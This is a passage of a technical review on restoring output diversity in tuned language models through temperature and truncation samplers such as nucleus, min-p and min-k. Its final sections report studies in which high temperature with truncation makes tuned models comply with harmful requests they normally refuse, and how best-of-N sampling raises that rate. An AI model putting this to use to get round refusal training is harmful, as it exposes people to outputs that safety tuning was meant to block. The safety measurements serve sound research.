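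Tuned models can still describe distributions they fail to sample. When Jang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write out the probabilities or list twenty draws in one answer, it came within 0.05 of every target. With one draw per call, its average distance from the targets was 0.52. A different prompt can therefore recover options that the model gives very little probability when prompted for a single draw.

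### Quality control and combined answers

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, reach a milder conclusion, attributing much of the apparent loss of variety to two improvements. Tuning suppresses irrelevant and unhelpful text, which would otherwise count as variety. It also makes answers longer, so that one response covers information that the pretrained model spreads over several. For example, a pretrained model might name a different cause of a war in each sample, while the tuned model lists all the causes every time. The tuned model would score lower on diversity, but each reader would learn more. They found little evidence that tuning suppresses useful information.

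Neither improvement can explain the failure to sample from stated distributions. Every option with positive probability in the target is a valid answer, so there is no bad text to remove, and each call can return only one option. Which finding matters for a quantilizer depends on what counts as an output. There may be little coverage to restore if outputs are essays that can set out several views. But if each output must be a single program or plan, a model that always produces the same one has lost coverage that longer answers can't replace.

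### Comparing tuned models with people

Skobelev and colleagues measure variety against human answers, and by that standard some tuned models have lost none. They divide the probability that two independent model answers to the same prompt agree by the probability that two people's answers agree. This collision ratio is 1 when the model is as varied as the people, 2 when it has half as many effective choices, and below 1 when it is more varied.

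The study tested four tuned models with two to four billion parameters on questions from three large opinion surveys, using a prompt that assigned the model a demographic group. Skobelev and colleagues cite earlier work by Bisbee and colleagues, whose synthetic respondents could match overall averages but not the variation between individuals, and by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, who warned that language models can understate the differences within identity groups. Three of the four models also showed too little variety, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, had medians between 0.99 and 1.10.

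A model can have a ratio near 1 and still match the human distribution poorly. Qwen3.5-2B's answers were about as varied as those of the people it imitated, but they were distributed differently. The median distance from the human distribution was at least 0.318 in every combination of model and survey, including those with Qwen3.5-2B. Raising this model's temperature would make its answers more varied than people's, but would not necessarily bring them closer to the human distribution.

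For programming, the study used accepted human solutions to contest problems as the reference. Exact repeats of whole programs are too rare to count, so it measured the similarity of programs' syntax trees, which represent their structure. The measure ignores comments and variable names. At T = 1, the two Gemma models were less varied than the human programmers, with median ratios of 1.04 and 1.64, and the two Qwen models were more varied, with ratios of 0.74 and 0.84.

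The Qwen result is weaker than it looks because only 43.1 percent of one model's outputs and 13.5 percent of the other's were readable as Python, and the comparison left out the rest. The human programs had all passed the contest's tests, while the models' programs only had to be readable, so some of the extra variety may be mistakes. The default settings also differed between the models, and one of the Qwen models produced reasoning text before its answer. Still, the results for the two kinds of task show that tuned models are not always too narrow and do not always need a higher temperature. Further training on human data moved the typical ratio towards 1 from both directions, so tuning does not have to reduce variety.

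### Wording, distinct answers and the original distribution

A higher diversity score can reflect any of three changes. Suppose a developer asks a tuned model to name a US national park, and the model used to answer "Yosemite". It might now vary its wording, answering "Yosemite, in California" in some samples. It might add distinct valid answers, such as Zion and Acadia. Or it might restore the pretrained distribution, naming each park as often as its pretrained version did. Each change can happen without the next. For example, a model could name every park in the country and still favour them in a different order from its pretrained version.

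A quantilizer benefits mainly from distinct valid answers, and different wordings of one answer add little unless the score depends on style. Restoring the pretrained distribution would matter to someone who wanted to rely on their earlier measurements of the pretrained model's behaviour.

Researchers often measure the diversity of stories and poems by turning each text into a vector with an embedding model and averaging the distances between pairs. This average doesn't separate differences in wording from differences in content. When a question has a known list of answers, researchers can count how many appear at least once, which matches the definition of coverage used here.

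For code and mathematics, the usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If c of n samples for a problem pass its tests, the standard estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

and the score is the average over all problems. With 200 samples and k = 100, a problem that the model solved once contributes 0.5, and one that it solved five times contributes 0.97. The measure therefore rewards rare successes, as best-of-100 sampling would if its score recognised correct solutions. It gives no credit for a second way of solving the same problem.

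### Code at temperatures up to 3

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Fithian, Skobelev and Han, 2026) tests the widest range of temperatures, as an alternative to the training method it proposes. In that method, a model solves each problem five times in a row, with its earlier attempts in view and a request for something different. The model is then trained on all five solutions as if each had come from the problem alone, without checking whether they are correct. The trained model should then produce, in independent samples, the variety that previously required the special prompt.

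Fithian and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which they call their base model although it is tuned. They sampled it at twelve temperatures from 0.6 to 3.0 on HumanEval+, a set of 164 small programming problems with thorough tests. Besides pass@100, they measured structural diversity, the average difference between the syntax trees of solutions that passed.

| Model and temperature | pass@100 | Structural diversity |
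|---|---|---|
| Tuned model, T = 0.8 | 0.851 | 0.072 |
| Tuned model, T = 2.6 | 0.910 | 0.175 |
| After the new training, T = 0.8 | 0.960 | 0.264 |

The score peaked at T = 2.6 and fell steeply near T = 3. The gain at the peak was about ten of the 164 problems. At T = 2.6, temperature achieved 54 percent of the new method's gain in both pass@100 and structural diversity. It more than doubled the diversity of the correct solutions, although no temperature tested reached the new method's level. These figures don't support as sharp a contrast as the study draws when it says that temperature recovers coverage but not structure.

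The comparison is uncertain because the confidence intervals for 0.910 and 0.960 overlap, and because choosing the best of twelve temperatures on the same problems slightly inflates the best one's score. Structural diversity uses only the first ten samples for each problem, and only problems where at least two of those samples are correct. Harder problems may drop out of this average at a high temperature, which could raise or lower it. The measure captures more than differences in wording, but it doesn't count distinct algorithms, because a loop and a more compact expression that does the same work can have different syntax trees.

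The peak is also surprisingly high, given that recall on Verine and colleagues' competition problems was already declining by T = 2. HumanEval+ problems require only short functions, which may explain part of the difference. The newer study's standard settings also discard the least likely 5 percent of probability at each step. If that cut-off stayed on as the temperature rose, it would have removed much of the unlikely text that makes high temperatures damaging. A developer therefore can't assume that 2.6 is a good setting without the cut-off or for longer programs.

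The experiments also give an example of effective absence. At T = 0.8, the tuned model failed all 200 attempts at each of 18 HumanEval+ problems that the retrained model solved. Two hundred failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.5 percent per attempt, so they don't show that the model couldn't solve these problems. The average also doesn't show which of the 18, if any, the model solved at the higher temperature.

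Fithian and colleagues applied their training to nine open models and found that it helped most when a model's correct solutions were very similar before training. The starting level of structural diversity explained 65 percent of the variation in the gains, and some of the more varied models lost coverage. Raising temperature may help the same models most, since both methods spread out a narrow distribution, but the study tested only retraining. The result still gives developers a reason to measure how similar a model's correct answers are before trying to diversify them.

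### Restoring layers at T = 1.5

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and Soh, 2026) tested whether variety lost in tuning was still missing at a raised temperature. Its method replaces a block of the tuned model's layers with the same layers from the pretrained version. In Llama 3.1 the block is six middle layers, while in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 it extends into the upper layers.

To choose each block, they prompted the model for a random digit or letter within a stated range and read the first token's probabilities directly, without sampling. Among blocks that kept at least 90 percent of the tuned model's probability on valid answers, they chose the one that spread this probability most evenly. Replacing more layers generally produced more variety and fewer valid answers.

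The main experiments ran at T = 1. On poems, stories and jokes, the restored models' outputs were on average 42.5 percent more varied by the embedding measure, and a judging model rated their quality 2.1 percent lower. On forty questions with many right answers, such as naming a national park, the share of known answers that appeared at least once in 128 samples rose by an average of 169.5 percent, while the share of correct responses fell by 1.8 percent. This test counts distinct valid answers, so rephrasing can't explain the increase.

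Zhang and colleagues then repeated the writing and question-answering tests at T = 1.5 on both the tuned and the restored models. The restored models were still more varied, with only small losses of quality. On these tasks, then, raising the temperature to 1.5 did not recover all the variety that restoring pretrained layers could.

The study compared only two temperatures, so a higher one might have recovered more. Both used min-p sampling, which here discarded every token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one, and this limits what raising the temperature can recover. The tests also didn't include the pretrained model, so they show that restored layers add distinct answers but not how close either method comes to the pretrained distribution.

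The restored models also solved more mathematics problems than the tuned ones at every number of attempts from 1 to 64. But the researchers selected problems that the tuned model got wrong when it always took the most likely token. This selection puts the tuned model at a disadvantage against any altered version of itself, so the writing and question-answering results are better evidence.

### Simulated survey answers up to T = 1.5

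Jang and colleagues tried raising the temperature on survey questions, which should be an easy case because each answer is a single number, so errors can't accumulate over a long text, and every option on the scale is valid. They gave GPT-4o questions from Pew Research Center surveys and descriptions of 100 imaginary respondents. Before raising the temperature, they ran 100 combinations of respondent and question 50 times each at T = 1. In 57 of those combinations, the model gave the same answer every time.

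They varied the temperature on thirteen of the questions and measured the distance between the pooled answers and the real survey results.

| Temperature | Average distance from the survey results |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.490 |
| 1.0 | 0.479 |
| 1.3 | 0.471 |
| 1.5 | 0.463 |

The distance fell with each increase in temperature, but by only 0.016 between T = 1 and T = 1.5. In a separate run on the same thirteen questions, rewording the questions and reordering the options between calls reduced it from 0.481 to 0.374 with the temperature left at 1. The distance is measured from human opinion, so these results don't show how distinct the wording of the outputs is or how close they are to the model's own pretrained distribution. OpenAI has not released a pretrained version of GPT-4o for comparison.

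A test on twenty questions suggests that temperature did so little because it added little variety to the answers. The researchers measured the entropy of repeated answers, which is zero when they are all the same and grows as they spread out. Raising the temperature to 1.5 added 0.069 nats (units of information) of entropy, while changing the prompts added 0.417. Per nat, the two methods improved the match with the survey by similar amounts, 0.21 for temperature and 0.27 for prompts, so the variety from temperature was about as useful as the variety from new prompts.

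The shortage comes from the large gap between the model's logits. On the 70/30 target, the leading answer was 14.75 nats ahead of the other, making it about 2.5 million times as likely. A 70/30 split requires a gap equal to the logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or 0.85 nats. Since temperature divides the gap, reaching the target would take a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2, at which the second answer would appear about six times in ten thousand calls.

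Removing that limit would not solve the problem. At T = 17, a token whose logit is 30 below the top token's would keep about 17 percent of the top token's weight, and a vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens that could never be valid answers. The required temperature also changes with the prompt. By the same calculation, a target of 50, 30 and 20 percent would need a temperature of about 7 to correct the ratio of the top two answers, and the most uneven five-way target would need at least 56. No finite temperature would work for a target split equally between two numbers.

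These figures describe only GPT-4o, and a temperature that helps one tuned model may be unnecessary or ineffective for another. When Jang and colleagues tested later models at T = 1, GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer to the 70/30 prompt in 77 percent of calls, close to the target, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer in every call. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers in 200 calls, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 every time.

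### Testing for the pretrained distribution

A direct test of recovery would sample a tuned model at several temperatures and compare the outputs at each one with those of its pretrained version. The comparison of Llama, Mistral and Qwen included tuned and pretrained versions but used only T = 1. The experiments on code, restored layers and survey answers raised the temperature but did not measure the distance to a pretrained model.

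The fixed-prompt experiment on Qwen2.5 allows a rough prediction of what such a test might find. The average probability of the most likely answer was 0.588 in the pretrained model and 0.849 in the tuned one. If the prompt offers five options and the other four share the remaining probability equally, raising the temperature to 1.8 would bring 0.849 back down to 0.588. If it offers only two, the temperature would have to be about 4.9. No single temperature would therefore suit both prompts, even with the same model and the same amount of narrowing. Researchers would have to find the best temperature for each type of prompt, check it on held-out prompts, and compare the full distributions as well as the probability of the most likely answer.

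## Cutting off the tail with nucleus, top-k and min-p sampling

Raising the temperature makes both useful and nonsensical tokens more likely, so developers usually combine it with truncation. Truncation sets the probability of low-ranked tokens to zero at each step and rescales the rest. The combination can restore coverage only if the useful tokens rank above the cut-off.

### Three rules on one distribution

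Suppose a model has five possible next tokens, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.008 and 0.002.

Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. With k = 3 it keeps the first three, whose probabilities total 0.99, and dividing each by that total gives 0.909, 0.061 and 0.030. It keeps three tokens at every step, however concentrated the model's distribution is.

Nucleus sampling, or top-p, adds up token probabilities from the most likely token down and stops as soon as the total reaches p. With p = 0.95, the first token brings the total to 0.90 and the second to 0.96, so it keeps two tokens.

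*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker et al., 2024) proposes min-p sampling, which keeps a token if its probability is at least m times that of the most likely token. With m = 0.1, the threshold here is 0.09, so only the first token passes. If the most likely token had a probability of only 0.05, the threshold would be 0.005 and many tokens could pass. Min-p therefore allows more choice when probability is spread over more tokens.

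### Temperature before or after truncation

Most samplers use both a temperature and a cut-off, and the order matters. If the temperature comes first, min-p keeps token i when

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{Z} \;\ge\; m\,\frac{p_{\max}^{1/T}}{Z},$$

where Z is the sum that rescales the probabilities. Cancelling Z and raising both sides to the power T gives

$$\frac{p_i}{p_{\max}} \;\ge\; m^T.$$

At m = 0.1 and T = 2, a token needs only a hundredth of the top token's original probability to survive. The second and third tokens, with ratios of 0.067 and 0.033, now survive, while the fourth narrowly fails at 0.0089. The fourth would survive at temperatures above about 2.05, and the fifth above about 2.65.

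If truncation comes first, min-p applies the original threshold of 0.1 and leaves one token, which then has a probability of 1 at every temperature.

| Rule | T = 1 | T = 2, temperature first | T = 2, truncation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.008, 0.002 | 0.632, 0.163, 0.115, 0.060, 0.030 | same |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 0.909, 0.061, 0.030 | 0.694, 0.179, 0.127 | same |
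| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.9375, 0.0625 | 0.651, 0.168, 0.119, 0.061 | 0.795, 0.205 |
| Min-p, m = 0.1 | 1 | 0.694, 0.179, 0.127 | 1 |

Top-k gives the same result whether truncation or temperature comes first, because temperature doesn't change the ranking of tokens. For min-p, switching the order is equivalent to changing the threshold m. For example, at T = 2, truncating first with m = 0.01 gives the same result as applying temperature first with m = 0.1. Nucleus sampling has no such simple conversion, because the number of extra tokens it keeps when temperature comes first depends on the whole distribution.

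Nguyen and colleagues write in an appendix that Hugging Face's Transformers library truncates first, while vLLM, another widely used program for running models, applies the temperature first. In their main text, however, they describe both as applying the temperature first. They add that this order is more common among open-source developers and commercial providers. A developer can check an installation by finding a prompt with next-token probabilities like those in the example and sampling one token a few hundred times at T = 2 and m = 0.1. Three different tokens will appear if the temperature is applied first, and only one if truncation is.

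### Why nucleus sampling leaks at high temperature

The leaky model from the analysis of recall shows how the rules differ when the vocabulary is large. At one step, a neglected half of the 100 acceptable tokens shares only 1 percent of the probability, and at another step, 99,900 unacceptable tokens share 0.1 percent. Temperature alone produced an acceptable text with a neglected token at most 4.9 percent of the time.

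At T = 2, the leak grows to half of the probability at its step. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95, applied after the temperature, removes only a tenth of the leak because the many tiny probabilities add up to a large total.

Min-p applies its cut-off to each token separately. At T = 1, each unacceptable token is about a millionth as likely as the most likely token, so m = 0.1 excludes it at any temperature below about 6. A neglected token is about a hundredth as likely as the most likely one, which is just enough for min-p to keep it at T = 2. At T = 1.9, every neglected token falls just below the cut-off, so the model never produces one. It produces an acceptable text with a neglected token 9 percent of the time at T = 2 and 24 percent of the time at T = 4.

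This example suits min-p because every neglected token is far more likely than every unacceptable one. If some neglected tokens were as unlikely as the unacceptable ones, no threshold could separate them.

### What loosening the cut-off can restore

Many systems truncate by default, so a developer who wants more variety might start by raising p or k. Suppose the pretrained model gave the fourth token in the example a probability of 0.2 and tuning cut it to 0.008. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 removes the token, and raising p to 1 restores its probability only to 0.008. No setting of p or k can restore the original 0.2 at T = 1, because a sampler with no truncation draws from π, the tuned model's distribution.

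Loosening the cut-off therefore restores only what the sampler had removed, though that can still be useful. In Verine and colleagues' story experiment, it would recover the recall lost to nucleus sampling. Tightening the cut-off has a drawback besides lost coverage. Rescaling makes the surviving tokens more likely than they were under π, which affects the quantilizer's bound.

### Rare outputs that truncation removes

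The developer has to raise the temperature to restore outputs that tuning suppressed, but truncation can then remove those same outputs. Whether it does depends on where in the text an output becomes unlikely.

Two solutions can each have a probability of one in a million for different reasons. One might require a token with probability 0.1 at each of six steps, where the only alternative has probability 0.9. The other might require a one-in-a-million token at a single step, where the alternative has almost all the probability. All other steps in both solutions are certain.

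At T = 2 and m = 0.1, with temperature applied before min-p, the required tokens in the six-step solution pass the cut-off easily. Each has a probability of 0.25, so the whole solution has a probability of about 0.00024, more than 200 times higher than before. The other solution would have a probability of 0.001 at T = 2 without truncation, but min-p reduces this to zero by removing its required token, so no amount of sampling at these settings can produce it. That token doesn't pass the cut-off until T = 6.

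Some of the losses in real tuned models are concentrated in this way. In Jang and colleagues' 70/30 test, GPT-4o's second answer was 14.75 nats behind the first. At T = 2, min-p with m = 0.1 removes any token more than 4.6 nats behind, so it would make the second answer impossible instead of very rare. Keeping that answer would require a temperature of at least 6.4.

### An early test on generated hypotheses

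An older experiment had this problem with nucleus sampling. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning*, gave a model a few example inputs and outputs and asked it to guess the rule connecting them. The model described each guess in words and wrote it as a Python program. A computer could then run all the programs and choose one that fitted every example, which resembles best-of-N selection.

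Two programs counted as the same if they returned the same outputs for the same inputs, so different wordings of one rule didn't count as different programs. At T = 1, on number-list problems that GPT-4o-mini failed to solve, 32 guesses contained only about eight different programs on average.

They then tried seven temperatures from 0 to 2 on those problems and on puzzles with small grids. At T = 1.67 and T = 2, many responses contained no readable program, so they added nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 at those two settings. This eliminated the unreadable responses, but the number of different programs was no higher than at T = 1.33. Accuracy stopped improving at about T = 1.

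Lee and colleagues suggest that nucleus sampling may have caused the plateau in variety by removing unusual but valid continuations. The experiment can't confirm this, because they used the cut-off only at the two highest temperatures. Variety might also have plateaued because the model could generate few other plausible rules. Still, the result shows that fixing incoherent text doesn't guarantee more distinct outputs. The experiment measured variety among all programs, including wrong ones, and separately whether the selected program was correct. Together these come closer to measuring coverage than a coherence rating does, although neither measures how many of the valid rules the model found.

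A different prompt at T = 1 worked better. The researchers first asked the model to list distinct concepts that might help, such as counting or arithmetic, and then asked for one guess based on each. With eight guesses per problem, GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy on four datasets rose from 39.2 to 43.7 percent, while the average number of different programs rose only from 4.21 to 4.58.

### The evidence for min-p

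Nguyen and colleagues tested min-p mainly on accuracy and writing quality, using Mistral and Llama models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. Their clearest results come from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require several steps of reasoning. These are the percentages of problems that Llama 3.1 8B, a tuned model, answered correctly:

| Sampler | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
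| No truncation | 75.2 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 80.1 | 32.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Min-p, m = 0.05 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 32.2 | 0.1 |

Min-p made little difference at T = 1 but a large difference at T = 1.5 and T = 2. The study's figures for m = 0.1 are even higher, but at T = 1.5, 2 and 3 they are identical to two decimal places for this model and a smaller one. One set was probably copied from the other by mistake, so the figures for m = 0.05 are safer to use.

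GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25 percent. With Mistral 7B, min-p scored 25.9 percent at T = 1 and 24.6 percent at T = 3, while nucleus sampling fell from 25.0 to 0.5 percent. Min-p kept the model's answers readable at T = 3, but these scores don't show that it preserved any knowledge. Llama 3.1 70B knew some of the material, and its score with min-p at m = 0.1 fell from 41.5 percent at T = 1 to 33.0 at T = 2 and 24.6 at T = 3.

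Accuracy also doesn't measure coverage. On GSM8K at T = 3, Mistral 7B solved no problems with m = 0.1 but 40.4 percent with m = 0.7. The higher setting keeps only tokens at least a third as likely as the most likely one. Greedy decoding scored 39.4 percent, though it always takes the most likely token and so gives only one answer to each problem.

One experiment comes closer to measuring coverage. The researchers tested min-p and nucleus sampling on GSM8K, each with 20 combinations of settings, and measured how widely the correct answers spread in an embedding space. Min-p generally achieved a better combination of accuracy and spread. This shows more variety among correct answers, but the measure can't distinguish different solution methods from different wording.

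The study also used GPT-4 Turbo to judge creative writing from a smaller model. GPT-4 Turbo chose min-p text at T = 1.5 and m = 0.1 over ordinary samples at T = 1 in 56.5 percent of comparisons, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. Nguyen and colleagues also found that human raters scored min-p higher than nucleus sampling on both quality and diversity. They acknowledge that high temperatures might help users get around safety training, but say they know of no such cases.

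### The dispute over min-p

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined this evidence and concluded that it does not show min-p to be better than other samplers. Their strongest criticism concerns the human ratings. Participants had scored short stories that Llama 3 70B generated at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3, on a scale from 1 to 10. The original report omitted the scores for sampling without truncation, which were a third of the total. It also ran one statistical test on all the settings combined, including a nucleus setting of p = 0.1 that produced very repetitive stories.

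Schaeffer and colleagues tested each comparison separately at the settings meant to give high diversity. Min-p scored significantly higher in 5 of 12 tests. After they corrected for the number of tests, only its advantage in quality over sampling without truncation at T = 3 remained significant. When they classified the participants' written comments, more people preferred sampling without truncation than min-p.

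The ratings are also weak evidence about coverage, whichever analysis is right. Every participant saw the same three stories for each setting, so adding raters could not show how much other stories would vary. With min-p at m = 0.05, the average diversity score was 7.74 at T = 1 and 7.66 at T = 3, so the scores show no gain from the higher temperature.

Nguyen and colleagues responded by revising their paper. They restored the missing scores, withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, and added a second human study. This one used vLLM, with temperature before truncation, and gave raters one complete story per setting. Average quality scores at the two stricter cut-offs were:

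| Sampler | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 7.43 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 6.67 | 7.37 | 1.23 |
| Min-p, m = 0.1 | 7.57 | 7.50 | 5.80 |

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the sharper differences to the new order of temperature and truncation, but that can't be the whole explanation. The order makes no difference without truncation, yet untruncated stories at T = 3 scored about 6.8 in the first study and about 1 in the second. The first study may have had another cut-off switched on by default, and raters in the second had explicit instructions to penalise incoherence.

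The new diversity scores are no better as evidence of coverage, because a single story can't show how much a model's outputs differ. One of the scores may also be wrong. For min-p at T = 2 and m = 0.05, the paper's table gives 7.80, but Schaeffer and colleagues calculate 5.80 from the published data.

The re-analysis also includes a much larger test on GSM8K, covering pretrained and tuned versions of nine models at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. Because the original study had tuned min-p more than the other samplers in its creative writing comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues tried six cut-off values for each sampler that uses one. They then compared the best score each sampler achieved from the same number of settings, and min-p scored about the same as the others. Nguyen and colleagues objected to the prompt format, but in a repeat with the standard format, min-p was ahead for only 2 of 12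 models.

This comparison lets each sampler use its best temperature, whereas Nguyen and colleagues compared samplers at the same temperature, which they defend as closer to how people use them. The best score at any temperature is the relevant measure for a developer who wants one correct answer. But a developer raising the temperature to recover rare outputs needs to know which cut-off does the least damage at T = 1.5 or T = 2, and there the original accuracy results still favour min-p over nucleus sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures, but stress that every sampler performs worse there than at ordinary ones. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge in their revised paper that quality is lower there than at the best low temperatures. Neither group tested whether the high-temperature samples included valid answers that ordinary sampling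 misses.

### Min-k and a cut-off that ignores temperature

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, tried to stop high temperatures from letting in more low-ranked tokens. Min-k sorts the logits from highest to lowest and looks for a large drop near the top. For each position i it computes

$$w_i = \frac{z_i-z_{i+1}}{i\,(z_{\max}-z_{\min})}$$

and it cuts off the ranking after the position with the largest value. Dividing by i gives more weight to drops near the top. A fallback can keep more tokens when all the logits are nearly equal. Only then does the sampler apply the temperature.

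Ding and colleagues prove that temperature can't move the cut-off, since dividing every logit by T divides both the drops and the total range by T. But any rule, including nucleus sampling and min-p, has this property if it is applied before the temperature. Their experiments therefore partly compare truncating first with applying the temperature first.

In the five-token example, the first drop is 2.71, and after division by i no later value exceeds 0.44. Min-k therefore keeps only the first token, and raising the temperature doesn't change that. In Ding and colleagues' example, their Llama model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" at a probability of about 0.50, "a" at 0.19 and "known" at 0.06. Min-k again keeps only the first token, "Paris". The sentence could also continue with "a" or "known", so the rule removes valid sentences along with any nonsense.

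This is why accuracy can remain stable at extreme temperatures. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B scored 77.4 percent with min-k at T = 1 and 74.8 percent at T = 10, while its score with min-p fell from 75.4 percent to zero. A judging model chose min-k's creative writing over greedy decoding's in 58.6 percent of comparisons at T = 1 and 52.8 percent at T = 10. Human raters showed no significant preference between min-k and another temperature-independent method in 200 comparisons.

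These tests measure accuracy and writing quality. In a further test, a judging model estimated that nearly all min-p text was incoherent from T = 2 upwards, which is hard to reconcile with min-p's 62.7 percent on GSM8K at that temperature. None of these tests counts distinct valid outputs, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that truncation may remove a correct token when its probability is as low as that of noise. Min-k is a good way to keep text coherent at high temperatures, but it may do so by preventing the temperature from having much effect.

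### High temperature only at low-risk steps

*Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) introduces selective sampling, which switches between two decoding methods within a text. Some steps in a mathematical solution allow many continuations, while at others a single wrong number can ruin the answer. Selective sampling therefore uses high-temperature min-p where a classifier predicts little risk of error and greedy decoding elsewhere.

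They define the risk after a partial text x as

$$\text{risk}(x) = R(x) - \mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\big[R([x,v])\big],$$

where R is 1 if completing the text greedily gives the right final answer and 0 otherwise, and v is a sampled next token. If greedy decoding would succeed but only 30 percent of sampled tokens still lead to the right answer, the risk is 0.7.

To collect training data, the researchers took problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved with greedy decoding. At successive steps in each solution, they substituted several likely next tokens, completed each version greedily and checked the answers. They then trained a linear classifier to predict risk from the model's internal activations. The classifier's performance leveled off at about 500 training problems.

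The comparison used three sets of mathematics problems, with 25 samples per problem at various temperatures. The area under the curve of accuracy against diversity rose from 0.38 with min-p to 0.42 on GSM8K, from 0.40 to 0.47 on a variant of GSM8K with altered names and numbers, and from 0.25 to 0.30 on competition problems. The improvement was clearest at high temperatures. A classifier trained on the competition problems also helped on the GSM8K variant, but a different language model would need its own classifier.

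Troshin and colleagues measured diversity only among correct answers, which prevents nonsense from inflating it. However, they counted distinct sequences of words, so two solutions with the same reasoning but different phrasing would count as diverse. They also used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under another language model, as a rough test of coherence. The results therefore cover accuracy, coherence and variety of wording, but not the number of distinct solutions.

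The training data are also a problem for a quantilizer, because the classifier was trained only on problems where greedy decoding succeeds, and best-of-N sampling is most useful where greedy decoding fails. On those harder problems, a correct solution must differ from the greedy one at some step. If the classifier marks that step as risky, selective sampling always takes the greedy token there and can never draw that solution. The classifier also predicts only wrong answers, and Troshin and colleagues did not measure whether the method affects toxic or otherwise undesirable text.

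## Whether harmful outputs return at high temperature

A tuned model rarely produces incoherent text or fluent text that tuning suppressed as harmful. A higher temperature makes both more likely. Truncation can remove much of the incoherent text, but it ranks tokens only by probability, so it can't distinguish a suppressed harmful answer from a suppressed useful one.

### Why truncation lets harmful text through

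*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) notes that developers designed truncation samplers to keep open-ended text coherent at high temperatures. In its experiments, truncation did not improve accuracy at T = 0.7 or T = 1 for models that stayed accurate without it. These samplers reduce incoherence but do not filter text by its meaning.

Suppose that a tuned model refuses a harmful request 97 percent of the time and complies 3 percent of the time, and that the first token of the reply determines whether it complies. At T = 1, min-p with m = 0.1 removes the complying token, because it is only 0.03 times as likely as the refusing one. At T = 2, with the temperature applied before min-p, the complying token passes the cut-off and the model complies 15 percent of the time. Min-p also keeps nonsense out of the rest of the harmful answer, so it stays readable.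 The probability of a useful but unusual solution with the same token probabilities would rise by the same amount.

Real models probably do make much of this decision early. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens of a reply. A harmful answer may therefore need only one or two unlikely tokens, followed by text that is quite likely given those tokens, while nonsense can enter at any step.

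In one pilot run, Howard and colleagues sampled from Llama 3.1 8B with its default nucleus setting, p = 0.9, which was not an effective cut-off at high temperature. The model's outputs were degenerate 70.5 percent of the time at T = 1.5 and 99.97 percent of the time at T = 2. A sampler like that is fairly harmless but useless. They switched the model to p-less sampling, a truncation rule with no setting to tune, which kept its text coherent. At T = 2, some of that coherent text complied with requests that the model would normally refuse.

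Changing the cut-off may not help much either. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied the decoding settings of two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Safety fell as the temperature rose, but changing p and k made little difference.

### Refusals at temperatures up to 2

The most detailed measurements come from Howard and colleagues, who tested seven tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 2,650 prompts from three safety benchmarks. The benchmarks label 1,300 of these prompts as requests to refuse and 1,350 as requests to answer. The researchers first ran every prompt through each model with greedy decoding, and the number of refusals ranged from 1,107 to 1,313 across the models. The researchers then drew ten samples per prompt at each of three temperatures, with truncation on.

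Three judging models classified the responses by majority vote, and a separate detector flagged degenerate text. In a check on 50 responses, the vote matched the majority of three human annotators 45 times. In all five disagreements, the vote classified the response as a refusal and most annotators did not, so the study may slightly undercount cases where the model stopped refusing.

At T = 2, a sample was still a coherent refusal 91.9 percent of the time on average, for prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding. The lowest figure for any model and benchmark was 84.0 percent and the highest was 97.9. The picture is worse if one asks how many of the refused prompts produced at least one coherent non-refusal among their ten samples:

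| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |

The share rises with temperature for every model, but by very different amounts. Between T = 1 and T = 2, Llama's share rises fivefold, while Qwen2.5's rises by less than half. Even at T = 1, ten samples from Qwen2.5 include a non-refusal for one refused prompt in six.

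### Ten samples instead of one

Someone who chats with a model sees one sample, so the average of 91.9 percent describes their risk fairly well. Best-of-N sampling increases the risk. A score for how thoroughly an output completes a task will usually rank an answer above a refusal, so one non-refusal among ten samples is enough for best-of-ten selection to return an answer. With such a score, the percentages in the table are roughly the chance that this selection overrides a refusal.

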